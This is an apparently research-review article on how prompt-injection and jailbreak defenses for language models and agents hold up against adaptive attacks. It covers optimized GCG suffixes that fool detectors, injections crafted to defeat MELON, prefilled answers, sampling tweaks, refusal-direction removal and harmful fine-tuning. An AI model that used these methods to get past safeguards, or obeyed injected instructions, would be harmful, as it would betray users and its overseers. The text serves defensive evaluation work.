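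MELON defends against an attacker who can change the websites, emails and files that an agent retrieves but can't see the model's inputs or outputs. The paper leaves out white-box attacks because most agents run on commercial models. It tests the defense against four fixed attack templates on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agents for banking, travel and office work. Across the four, MELON cut the average attack success rate on GPT-4o from 16% to 0.24%.

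The paper's title calls the defense provable. The proof concerns a version with *n* different neutral requests, each of which yields a similarity score. The defense reports an attack if the average score exceeds a threshold θ. If the expected score for an attack is μ, and μ is above θ, then the probability of missing the attack is at most

$$e^{-2n(\mu-\theta)^2}$$

With μ = 0.7, θ = 0.5 and 100 neutral requests, the bound is about 0.03%, but the main experiments used only one neutral request. The attacker also writes the text that determines μ. An injection that takes effect only when the agent is working on the user's real task can push μ below θ, where the bound no longer applies. SmoothLLM's theorem had a similar weakness because it also assumed something about the attack that an attacker could change.

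### Eight defenses for agents

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defenses on two agents built from small open-weight models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B. It appeared in the Findings of NAACL, a language technology conference. The attacker has white-box access to the agent, the defense and the prompts, but can change only the outside content the agent reads.

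Each attack adds an optimized string to the injected instruction. Most use GCG, the suffix search that SmoothLLM was built to stop, but change its goal to finding a string that makes the agent start to call the attacker's tool.

| Defense | What it does | How the attack adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained detector | Classifies outside text as safe or not | The string must also make the detector answer "safe" |
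| Language-model detector | Asks a language model whether the text is an attack | The string must also make that model answer "No" |
| Perplexity filter | Rejects improbable text | A related search, AutoDAN, builds more fluent strings |
| Warning | Tells the agent to ignore outside commands | GCG runs with the warning in place |
| Delimiters | Put marks around the outside text | GCG runs with the marks in place |
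| Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | GCG runs with the repeated request in place |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the outside text | A second string makes the paraphraser reproduce the first |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | Trains the agent on failed attacks | GCG runs on the retrained agent |

For the two detectors, the attacker has to fool the agent and the detector with the same string. Where both use the same tokens, the search minimizes a weighted sum of two losses:

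$$\alpha L_{\text{attack}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{detect}}$$

The first is low when the agent calls the attacker's tool, and the second is low when the detector sees nothing wrong.

Zhan and colleagues ran 100 cases, half aimed at direct harm, such as an unauthorized payment, and half at stealing data. With no defense and no optimized string, the injections succeeded in 56% of cases on the Vicuna agent and 9% on the Llama agent. The best defense cut the Vicuna figure to 12%. When the attacks included strings optimized against each defense, they succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defense tested on both agents. Only six defenses were tested on Llama, whose conversation format already separates outside text. These rates are easier to trust than most jailbreak figures because checking whether an agent called the attacker's tool doesn't require judging how harmful an answer is.

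For two of the defenses, they also tried ordinary GCG strings, optimized on an agent without the defense:

| Defense | Agent | Ordinary GCG string | Adapted string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Vicuna | 24% | 76% |
| Perplexity filter | Llama | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing | Llama | 8% | 54% |

A researcher who tested paraphrasing on the Llama agent with a standard attack would have reported that the attack succeeded 8% of the time. GCG is a strong attack, but a string optimized without the defense in place is still a static attack on that defense.

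Zhan and colleagues didn't test combinations of defenses or measure how the defenses affect ordinary work. Their strings also target only the agent's first action. Stealing data takes two actions, one to fetch the data and one to send it. On the Vicuna agent, the adapted attacks succeeded less often at stealing data (68% on average) than at direct harm (90%).

### Twelve defenses and four ways to attack them

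Nasr and colleagues posted a broader test, in which they attacked 12 defenses, in October 2025 and published it at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2026. Ten of the defenses address prompt injection, and the other two, RPO and circuit breakers, address jailbreaks. The team came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations. One member, Chawin Sitawarin, had helped design StruQ, one of the 12 defenses.

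In all their attacks, the attacker repeatedly proposes some texts, scores the results, keeps the most promising texts and uses them to propose better ones.

| Method | How it proposes new texts | Defenses attacked | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | GCG | RPO | 500 steps of 512 queries in GCG's original setup |
| Reinforcement learning | A language model, retrained on its own successes | RPO, circuit breakers, StruQ, Data Sentinel | 32 sessions of five tries per sample |
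| Search | Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites earlier texts | The other eight | Up to 800 queries per scenario |
| People | Contestants write their own | The other eight | Over 500 people competing for $20,000 |

The reinforcement learning attacker had no safety training and received the methods section of each defense's paper. In the search, a second model graded each attempt from 1 to 10 so the attacker could build on attempts that nearly worked. Contestants typed injections into a web page and watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls.

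The next table gives the success rates. Earlier results marked "Fixed" come from a single standard template that Nasr and colleagues ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other earlier results come from the original papers. Nasr and colleagues give no earlier rate for RPO in their text. Where they tried several models, the last column shows the result for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defense | How it works | Earlier result | Adaptive attack |
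|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text | Under 2% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Fixed: 21% | 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimized prompt | – | 98% |
| Circuit breakers | Disrupts harmful answers | 4% to 10% on average | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to separate prompt and data | "Secure" against handwritten attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | 2% | 96% |
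| Protect AI | Filter | Fixed: 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | Fixed: 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filter | Fixed: 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Google's filter | Fixed: 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Near zero | Over 80% |
| MELON | Compares two runs | 0.24% | 89% |

The figure for Data Sentinel measures how accurately the hijacked model did the attacker's task instead of the user's. The hijacked model did that task about as well as an undefended model.

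The original tests were too weak, but the table doesn't show how much each defense contributed, because the earlier and later figures often come from different models and tasks. For spotlighting and sandwiching, Nasr and colleagues contrast success rates "as low as 1%" under fixed attacks with rates above 95% when attackers used search. The 1% appears to come from a test that added spotlighting to MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, spotlighting hardly helped even against the fixed template, which succeeded 28% of the time with it and 30% without it.

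A fixed attack can make a vulnerable model look safe. With no defense, the template never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, while the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios.

The search did not always reach the headline success rate of more than 90%. Against PIGuard, it succeeded 71% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 61% on Llama 3.3 and 49% on GPT-5 Mini. But PIGuard also blocked a lot of legitimate work. The Gemini agent completed 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without it.

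GPT-5 Mini itself was another exception, with success rates between 47% and 81% depending on the defense. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would raise these rates, but they didn't test this. They also write that defenses based on prompting gave no improvement over an undefended model, but spotlighting cut the search's success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. That drop seems too large to be chance in a sample of 80 scenarios, although Nasr and colleagues say the search varies a lot from run to run.

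On Llama 3.3, an attacker who knew nothing about the MELON defense succeeded against it 76% of the time. When the attacker could read the paper and the code, the search soon found injections that gave one instruction for the user's task and another for a summary, and success rose to 95%. Attacks of this kind take μ below the threshold in MELON's proof.

StruQ is harder to classify because reinforcement learning produced the attack that broke it, but a person could easily have written the same text, which is plain English that imitates a system prompt. If the paper's claim about handwritten attacks covers texts of this kind, the break is in scope. Otherwise it looks out of scope, because the paper claimed only an improvement against optimized attacks.

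Nasr and colleagues state several limits of their own study. They wanted to know whether each defense could be broken, not how hard that was. Their automated attacks are less reliable than PGD is on images, so a failed attack would prove little. The automated attacker can also exploit the scoring. Against StruQ, it learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed nothing about the defense. The researchers therefore checked all the successful attacks by hand.

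### What more attempts add

Fixed lists do have the advantage that every model faces the same attacks. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska et al., 2026) compared 34 models using 194,331 attacks written by volunteers and other members of the public. Precedent probably also helps keep established test setups in use. In the submission record of *CachePrune* (2025), another injection defense, an author defends the paper's setting as "following the previous works" and adds that "they may not be familiar with this area", apparently meaning the reviewers.

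Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured what a first attempt misses. Their benchmark, published at ICML 2026, has 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another. The attacker gets up to 15 rounds and sees the defender's earlier answers. The defender starts afresh each time and remembers nothing. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in 945 contests altogether. These are the shares of contests that the attacker had won by each round:

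| Defender | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 3.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 2.2% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 5.1% | 7.3% | 13.0% | 16.8% |

Success was still rising at round 15, where Jain and colleagues stopped to save computation. The later version of the paper slightly lowered the conference abstract's figures for 15 rounds, which were 8.3% to 19.0%. The scoring rule affects the results more than this revision does, since counting every appearance of protected text, even inside a refusal, would raise the overall rate from 11% to 16%.

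The gain comes mainly from learning from earlier attempts rather than from repetition. In three of the scenarios, Jain and colleagues gave 15 tries both to attackers who could see their earlier attempts and to attackers who couldn't. The first group won 13 of 36 contests, and the second won none. The formula for independent tries would therefore have given poor estimates here.

They also tested adding a paragraph that tells the defender to distrust later additions that contradict the main text. Across six scenarios with Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker, this lowered the attack success rate from 41% to 26%. In one scenario, the attacker forges new reviewer scores to get a weak paper accepted at a conference, and the paragraph reduced successes from 13 of 45 to none. In another, the attacker tries to extract a previous user's password, and the paragraph made no difference (18 of 45 attempts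 succeeded both with and without it). Added instructions can therefore stop particular tricks, even against an attacker who learns from failures.

The two studies report very different attack success rates even on the same model. Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded in every scenario against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, typically within about 13 queries, while Jain and colleagues' attackers succeeded against it 17% of the time in 15 rounds. The tasks differ, and Nasr and colleagues' search graded its near misses and kept a pool of the best ones. Jain and colleagues also note that their attackers sometimes refused to attack. The strength of an adaptive test depends on its attacker, and readers can't judge that attacker's strength from the label "adaptive" alone.

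### Are these attackers stronger than real ones?

Defenders can object that these researchers gave their attackers more access and computing power than a real attacker would have. The objection about access is largely fair for Zhan and colleagues, because their attacks need gradients from the agent and often from the defense, which outsiders can't get from a commercial product. Some of the attacks by Nasr and colleagues also used privileged information. Their search used the filters' confidence scores, and against Data Sentinel the attacker's score depended on how likely the model was to repeat the secret key. The attacker could also see the agent's outputs, which MELON's threat model doesn't allow.

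The objection that the search needs too much computing power is weaker. The search stopped at 800 queries per scenario, compared with about 256,000 for one GCG suffix at default settings, and usually made little progress after the first 100 or 200. Among successful attacks on defended versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries ranged from 14 for spotlighting to 46 for PIGuard. The highest median for any combination of model and defense was 110, for MELON on GPT-5 Mini, and someone with an ordinary account could send that many.

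The contestants' results are the best evidence against the objection. Contestants had no access to weights, gradients or confidence scores, and the organizers hid the models' names and didn't say which challenges had a defense. Each challenge was beaten by at least one contestant. People and the automated search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and the best contestant who tried them all did about as well, succeeding in 75%.

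Most individual submissions failed, and some defenses may have made success rarer. In one office task on Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defense and 0.4% succeeded against MELON. If tries were independent, an attacker would need about six for an even chance of success without a defense and over 170 against MELON. That is useful protection if something limits the number of tries. But the effect wasn't consistent. On GPT-5 with little reasoning, submissions succeeded slightly more often with MELON than without it, and on several models they succeeded more than twice as often against PromptGuard as against no defense. These percentages are only rough guides because beginners and experts submitted different numbers of attacks.

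The objection is most convincing on the question of feedback. The contestants had one real advantage: they could watch the agent respond. Someone who sends an injection to a stranger's assistant may never find out what happened, and Jain and colleagues' attackers gained nothing without feedback.

But attackers can build their own copy of an assistant that combines a popular model with a published defense, find an injection that works, and then use it on strangers. A private or unusual setup makes this harder. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attack sequences against the same model, the sequences worked again in 67% of trials, compared with 12% against a different model. Attackers can also send one injection to thousands of people, so even a low success rate produces victims.

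Excluding adaptive attackers therefore meets the three conditions for an exclusion that matters, at least for products built from widely available parts. A company can't rely on a near-zero attack success rate from a fixed list. It also doesn't know how much time and money real attackers would need to get past a given defense, because the researchers in these studies didn't set out to measure that.

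### Designs that don't have to recognize an attack

Newer defenses take adaptive attackers into account. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier defenses failed partly because they looked for known attack patterns instead of checking whether each embedded instruction was relevant to the user's task. Checking relevance is probably a better approach, but the model can still misjudge it. Many of the injections that worked for Nasr and colleagues present the attacker's instruction as a necessary step in the user's task to make it seem relevant.

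"Plan-then-execute" systems choose their tools or steps from the user's request alone, before reading any outside text, so an injection can't add a step to the plan. Nasr and colleagues name three such designs, Tool Filter, CaMeL and IPIGuard. They left out all three because their attack was bound to fail in most of the scenarios they had chosen. Five of the researchers had also worked on CaMeL, but leaving it out didn't favor it, because including it would have made it look good.

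Such a guarantee doesn't cover tasks the assistant can't plan in advance. If a user asks it to do everything on an online to-do list, for example, it has to read the list before it can plan. Choosing tools in advance also fails if the model chooses badly. Zhu and colleagues found that Tool Filter reduced the share of ordinary tasks GPT-4o completed from 80% to 66%. On o3-mini and Llama 3.3, it blocked nearly all the tools, and the share fell to about 4%.

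An attacker may also need only the tools that the user's task requires. If the task involves sending an email, permission to use email doesn't restrict who the assistant writes to or what it says. With the strongest of the four templates, 6.5% of attacks on GPT-4o got past Tool Filter.

Finally, some attacks need no tools. Of the 66 attacks that got past MELON in one analysis, 73% worked through what the agent told the user, for example by recommending an expensive purchase. A fixed plan doesn't prevent this either. An assistant allowed only to read and summarize hotel reviews could still tell the traveler about Biscuit, or recommend the wrong hotel. Nasr and colleagues suggest testing these designs on tasks where the plan has to depend on what the agent reads, since those are the tasks where an injection could still change what the agent does.

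## System prompts, prefilled answers and other settings left out of jailbreak tests

The prompt injection studies mostly varied what the attacker wrote. Jailbreak results also depend on the system prompt, how the model's words are sampled, whether anyone can prefill the answer, and whether filters check the input and output. If a team tests only one configuration, the same model may look much safer or much less safe in others.

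### Who controls the settings

Up to three parties share control of a hosted model. The provider runs it, a developer may build a product on it through the provider's programming interface (API), and users type into that product. Someone who downloads an open-weight model takes over all three roles.

| Setting | Who controls it in a hosted service | What the owner of a downloaded copy can do |
|---|---|---|
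| System prompt | The provider in its own chat app, the developer in other products | Delete or replace it |
| Sampling (how the program picks words) | The provider, or the developer within the provider's limits | Choose any method |
| Prefilling | The developer, if the provider offers it | Write any opening |
| Filters | The provider, plus the developer for any extra ones | Leave them out |
| Internal representations | The provider | Read and change them |

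An attacker using a chat app controls none of these settings, but a developer account may give the same attacker the first three. A paper that assumes an ordinary user therefore excludes anyone willing to sign up for API access. Filters make the biggest difference between hosted and downloaded models, because only a hosted model can rely on them. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) makes this point.

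### Sampling and refusals

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The program that runs the model turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. If token *i* has the score *zᵢ*, its probability is

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

*T* is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it more evenly. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Top-k sampling draws only from the *k* most probable tokens, and top-p sampling draws from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*.

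Suppose a model can open its answer to a forbidden request only by refusing or agreeing, and at a temperature of 1 it agrees 1% of the time. Under greedy decoding, it always refuses, so a tester would report an attack success rate of zero. At a temperature of 2, it agrees about 9% of the time, so an attacker who makes ten independent tries has a 62% chance of at least one agreement.

In *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023), Huang and colleagues attacked open models by changing only their system prompts and sampling settings, so the attacker didn't need gradients or a cleverly worded request. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), which proposes a way to preserve refusals at high temperatures, cites their work as evidence that changing settings such as temperature is enough to make models trained to refuse give substantially more harmful answers.

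The safety of later models still depends on temperature. *SafeChain* (2025) studied models that write out long reasoning before they answer. As the temperature rose to 1.2, the safety score of one small DeepSeek-R1 model fell from 30% to under 20%. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found the same trend in two models with extra safety training. Attacks from WildJailbreak, a difficult set of jailbreak prompts, succeeded much more often once the temperature passed 0.8.

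Both papers found that top-p and top-k mattered less, but *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) found a large effect from top-k. On Llama 3.1 8B, its method found jailbroken answers in more than 90% of cases for every value of *k*, well above the rate for top-p. The results probably differ because the first two papers sampled answers as a user would receive them, so very improbable tokens rarely came up. The third searched within a time limit for any harmful answer the settings allowed, and top-k keeps *k* tokens available however improbable they are. Sampling is suited to studying typical use, and searching to studying a patient attacker.

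*Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* also criticizes jailbreak research for testing almost only greedy decoding, although deployed models usually sample. Greedy decoding makes results easier to reproduce, but it records only the model's most probable answer, and an attacker who can ask repeatedly isn't limited to that answer.

### Attacks that use each provider's features

In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (ICLR 2025), Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion looked for a weakness in each model's API as well as in the model. They used 50 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful if GPT-4 rated the answer 10 out of 10 for harmfulness.

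For models that reveal token probabilities, they wrote a prompt and added a 25-token suffix. They then changed a few of those tokens at random and kept the change if it made the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure". They allowed up to 10,000 steps and ten restarts. An attacker can use the probabilities to tell which failed attempts came closest, much as the graded near misses were used in the search by Nasr and colleagues. For harder requests, they started from a suffix that had worked on an easier one.

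OpenAI's API showed the probabilities of only the 20 most likely tokens, which was usually enough for the search. Randomness caused more trouble, because identical queries returned different probabilities even at a temperature of zero. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, didn't reveal probabilities but let developers prefill answers, so the attack needed no search.

| Model | Simpler attack | Success | Adapted attack | Success |
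|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Standard prompt | 0% | Prompt, search and a reused suffix | 100% |
| R2D2 (trained to resist GCG) | Standard prompt and search | 12% | A different kind of prompt and search | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Standard prompt | 28% | Prompt, search and a reused suffix | 96% |
| GPT-4o | Standard prompt | 0% | Custom prompt, search and a reused suffix | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Prompt and suffix found on GPT-4 | 0% | Prompt and prefilling | 100% |
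| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prompt and suffix found on GPT-4 | 96% | Prompt and prefilling | 100% |

The results for Claude 3 Opus show most clearly why leaving out a feature overstates safety. Testers who only reused attacks from GPT-4 would have given it a perfect safety score, but any developer could have jailbroken it on every request by prefilling its answers. Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that testing with even a large collection of static attacks can greatly overestimate robustness. No single method in their study worked well on every model, so adding one more attack to a standard list wouldn't solve the problem.

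The success rates of 100% depend on a large attack budget and an imperfect judge. The attack on Claude 2.1 used up to 100 restarts per request, and about 20% of its apparent successes were false positives. Even a perfect score from the judge doesn't guarantee that an answer would help an attacker. For the Claude models and GPT-4o, the researchers put part of the attack into the system prompt, which a developer can do but a user of the chat app can't.

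Providers can also withdraw a feature, which changes what a realistic test should include. Anthropic's developer guide *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once advertised prefilling as a "unique ability". Starting with the Claude 4.6 models, the API returns an error when a developer tries it. A test of these newer models can therefore omit prefilling without missing anything a customer could do with it, although the same omission in 2024 hid a complete failure. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), the company also removed the temperature, top-p and top-k settings from its Python library in August 2026. The notes list them among long-deprecated features, so security may not have been the reason.

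### The same words in a different place

Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, isolated the effect of prefilling on 32 open models. They wrote a short text that imitates a model starting to plan a harmful answer, and placed it either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the model's answer. Placing it at the end of the message raised the average attack success rate by 3 to 5 percentage points, while placing the same kind of text at the start of the answer raised it by 35 to 41 points. For one model, Seed-OSS-36B, the rate rose from 0.6% to 96.5%.

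Results from prefilling attacks suggest that safety training teaches a model to assess a user's request, but seldom to reassess text already in its answer. If the answer begins by agreeing, the model therefore tends to continue it.

They also tried the attack on hosted models. These are attack success rates on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests:

| Hosted model | Plain request | With the added text |
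|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, prefilling feature | 1.7% | 59.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, feature for filling gaps in a text | 40.6% | 93.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro and Flash | 0.8% to 1.5% | 76% to 84% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.5% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Even with no attack, DeepSeek V3.2 gave harmful answers to 1.7% of requests sent through one feature and 40.6% of those sent through another. Neither figure alone describes the model's safety, so a paper that reports one without naming the feature would mislead its readers.

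The low figures at the bottom of the table have different explanations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still accepted prefilled answers, so its result is evidence of resistance, at least to this text. For GPT-5.2, Li, Zhen and colleagues sent the text in the format that Claude uses, and OpenAI's service may not have treated it as the start of an answer. Grok's service returned error messages, which the researchers attribute to a separate safety mechanism. The 7.3% therefore describes Grok together with that mechanism, and an outsider can't tell how the model would do alone.

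### One prompt, or the bare model

Two papers from 2026 handle this problem in nearly opposite ways. In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who can only send one text prompt to a deployed model. This attacker can't change the system instructions or sampling settings, send a second message, or adapt the prompt to the model. The team hid harmful requests in 40 short cyberpunk stories and asked 26 models to analyze the plots. On average, 71.3% of attacks succeeded. Rates ranged from about a third for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3 Max.

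Any user could do the same, so a provider can't dismiss a high rate by saying the attacker had special access. All the models also received the same prompts under their providers' default safety settings. But a low rate is hard to interpret. Claude Haiku 4.5 may have done better because of its training or because of safeguards the provider had placed around it, and this design can't distinguish the two. It also can't show whether a reworded story or a follow-up question would have worked. The 71.3% average is uncertain too, because according to the caption of one results table, it covers only the ten best-performing prompts. If the caption is right, the average over all 40 stories would be lower.

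*Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking* (Chen, Dong and Xie, ICML 2026) studies "bare LLMs" and explicitly excludes commercial chatbots. Its attacker runs the model and can change the outputs of its internal components while it writes an answer. The attack estimates which direction in the model's internal representations separates complying from refusing, then pushes the model toward complying. A judge labels the answers, and the attacker uses the labels to improve the estimate. On models that developers had hardened against jailbreaks, the attack raised the average harmfulness score from 6% to 70%.

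This threat model is well suited to testing whether defensive training removed an ability or only made it harder to reach, a question the embedding attack also raised about circuit breakers. It can't be used to estimate how often users will jailbreak a company's chatbot, because those users can't access the model's internals. Chen and colleagues also rule out gradients, which is odd for an attacker who has the weights. That restriction limits the attacker's effort and computing power, not access. It doesn't weaken their finding, since an attacker who also used gradients should do at least as well.

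The headline figures of 71.3% and 70% measure different things. The first is the share of stories that worked on deployed services, and the second is a harmfulness score for hardened models tested without any surrounding system.

### Tampering without training

Researchers who try to protect open-weight models have focused on harmful fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at ICML in 2026, argues that this is too narrow, because people who run a model themselves may not need to modify its weights. It tests Qwen3.5-9B, SafeLM-1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B. SafeLM's developers built safety into its initial training, and the version of Llama tested has a "self-destructive" safeguard, which is meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities.

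One attack combined a malicious system prompt with a prefilled answer, and the other suppressed the internal signal that leads the model to refuse. The study reports substantial increases in harmful answers. It also finds that safeguards against harmful fine-tuning still fail easily under these attacks, which take fewer resources than fine-tuning. It recommends that developers test for tampering with prompts, internal representations and weights before releasing a model.

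Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) provide figures for a similar experiment in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. They explain that the defenses are weak because a model has already learned a lot of harmful information from its original training data. Fine-tuning therefore often just stops the model from refusing, and any other method that stops the refusals also works.

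They tested two safeguards on Llama 3.1 8B: SEAM, which is self-destructive, and TAR, which trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. One of their attacks prefilled every answer with the same general opening. The other removed the refusal signal by editing the weights directly, with no training. These are the attack success rates in percent on BeaverTails, a collection of harmful requests:

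| Safeguard | No attack | Prefilled opening | Refusal removed, one setting | Refusal removed, best of 96 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original training | 13 | 20 | – | 85 |
| SEAM | 2 | 6 | 58 | 73 |
| TAR | 5 | 9 | 6 | 26 |

In the last column, a request counts as broken if any of 96 versions of the attack worked, so part of the increase comes from the number of tries. The column for a single setting, which the attacker chose beforehand using other requests, is a fairer comparison. By that measure, SEAM still failed badly. TAR held up on these requests, but on AdvBench the single setting succeeded against it 30% of the time.

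The TAR results call for some caution. Kuo and colleagues trained both safeguards themselves, and their versions may differ from the originals. The full attack on TAR has a HarmBench success rate of 33% in one of their tables and 77% in another. They also propose a repair that adds refusal removal to the attacks used in training. The repair reduced the success of these attacks by 10% to 20%.

Prefilling looks weak in this table mainly because the opening was so generic. Struppek and colleagues tested 23 kinds of prefilled text on 50 open-weight models, with five versions of each kind. To rule out extra tries as the reason for any difference, they also had every model answer each request 115 times without prefilling. On six large recent models, a general offer to help succeeded 20% of the time on average, an opening that named the topic 47%, and the best kind 74%. An attacker who could use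 all 23 kinds succeeded on nearly every request to almost all of these models, and on 75% of requests to the most resistant, Qwen3-Next Thinking. Papers that report testing prefilling may therefore have tested attacks of very different strength, just as "adaptive" could mean very different things in the injection studies.

GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, gave harmful answers to only 25% of requests when the attacker prefilled its reasoning, but to at least 99% when the attacker made it skip the reasoning and prefilled the answer. Skipping the reasoning also lowered the model's score on one mathematics test by 10 to 54 percentage points, so the attack might produce poor answers to technical questions. But a prefilled text written specifically for this model succeeded 92% of the time and lowered the score by only about five points.

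Several other models wrote harmful instructions in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues count these cases as successful attacks, which is right for a downloaded model because its owner can read everything it writes. A hosted service that hides the reasoning would show the user only the refusal, so the same output could count as a failed attack there. Their requests were also fairly general, and automatic judges scored the answers without anyone checking whether the instructions would work.

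### An attempt at a common threat model

With so many possible settings, attack success rates from different papers are hard to compare. Boreiko and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, tried to solve this by holding every attack to the same two limits. One is the total amount of computation. The other is perplexity, a measure of how far a text departs from natural language. For a text of *n* tokens *w₁* to *wₙ*, it is

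$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(w_i\mid w_{i-N+1},\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

An N-gram model estimates each probability *P* by counting how often short runs of *N* tokens occur in ordinary text, here a trillion tokens of it. Gibberish suffixes like those from GCG get a high perplexity because their tokens rarely occur together. Other researchers usually measure perplexity with a language model, so their results depend on which one they choose. Using N-gram counts avoids that dependence and lets anyone see which part of a prompt made it improbable.

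Limits like these let researchers compare prompt-search methods fairly, provided they adapt each method to the limits. *A Realistic Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, an early version of the paper presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024, reported that even the best attacks struggled to exceed a 40% success rate against safety-tuned models. It concluded that models in a realistic chat were less vulnerable than people had believed. The version published at ICML in 2025 drops "realistic" from the title and the 40% figure from the abstract, but it still reports that attacks succeed less often against safety-tuned models than earlier work had suggested.

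Boreiko and colleagues' threat model doesn't let the attacker prefill an answer, remove the system prompt or change the template that marks who is speaking. Those rules are sensible for a chat app, but the owner of a downloaded model can break all three. A prefilled answer is usually fluent and takes almost no computation, so it would easily meet the limits on fluency and computation, and only the separate ban excludes it. The computation limit also ignores the hours people spend writing attacks like the stories of Bisconti and colleagues, which an N-gram model would probably score as ordinary prose. Boreiko and colleagues can therefore rank automated attacks on a chat service, but their ranking can't help a developer decide whether a model is safe to release for download.

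## Fine-tuning attacks: authors and reviewers disagree about who the attacker is

Most of the attackers described so far left the model's weights alone, but fine-tuning changes them. Someone supplies example questions with the answers the model should give, and further training adjusts the weights until the model answers similarly. Some companies sell this as a service, and anyone can do it with an open-weight model. In 2023 several research groups found that a small amount of fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training. Researchers have since disagreed about who would do this and why, and the answer determines which defenses could work.

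### The 2023 findings

The survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) lists five papers that reported between 4 October and 9 November 2023 that fine-tuning can compromise a model's safety. In one of the five, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned both GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's API, and the small chat version of Llama 2, from its published weights.

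Fine-tuning looks for a change Δθ to the weights θ that makes the supplied answers more likely:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m}-\log P(a_i\mid s_i,u_i;\,\theta+\Delta\theta)$$

Here *sᵢ* is the system prompt of example *i*, *uᵢ* the user's message and *aᵢ* the desired answer. The formula has no term for the refusals the model learned earlier, so they survive only if the new examples happen not to disturb them.

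Qi and colleagues tested the models on 330 requests that Meta's or OpenAI's usage policies forbid. GPT-4 rated each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share of answers that got a 5.

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | After | Llama 2, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
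| 10 examples of an obedient character | 0% | 87.3% | 0% | 68.2% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Training on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and took only five weight updates for Llama 2. The examples of an obedient character contained nothing harmful, but they trained the model to take on a new identity that puts following instructions first.

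*Shadow Alignment* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found much the same in eight open models from five organizations. The attack took 100 harmful examples and an hour on one GPU. The models still answered ordinary questions properly, so an attacker can make a model comply with harmful requests without ruining it for ordinary use.

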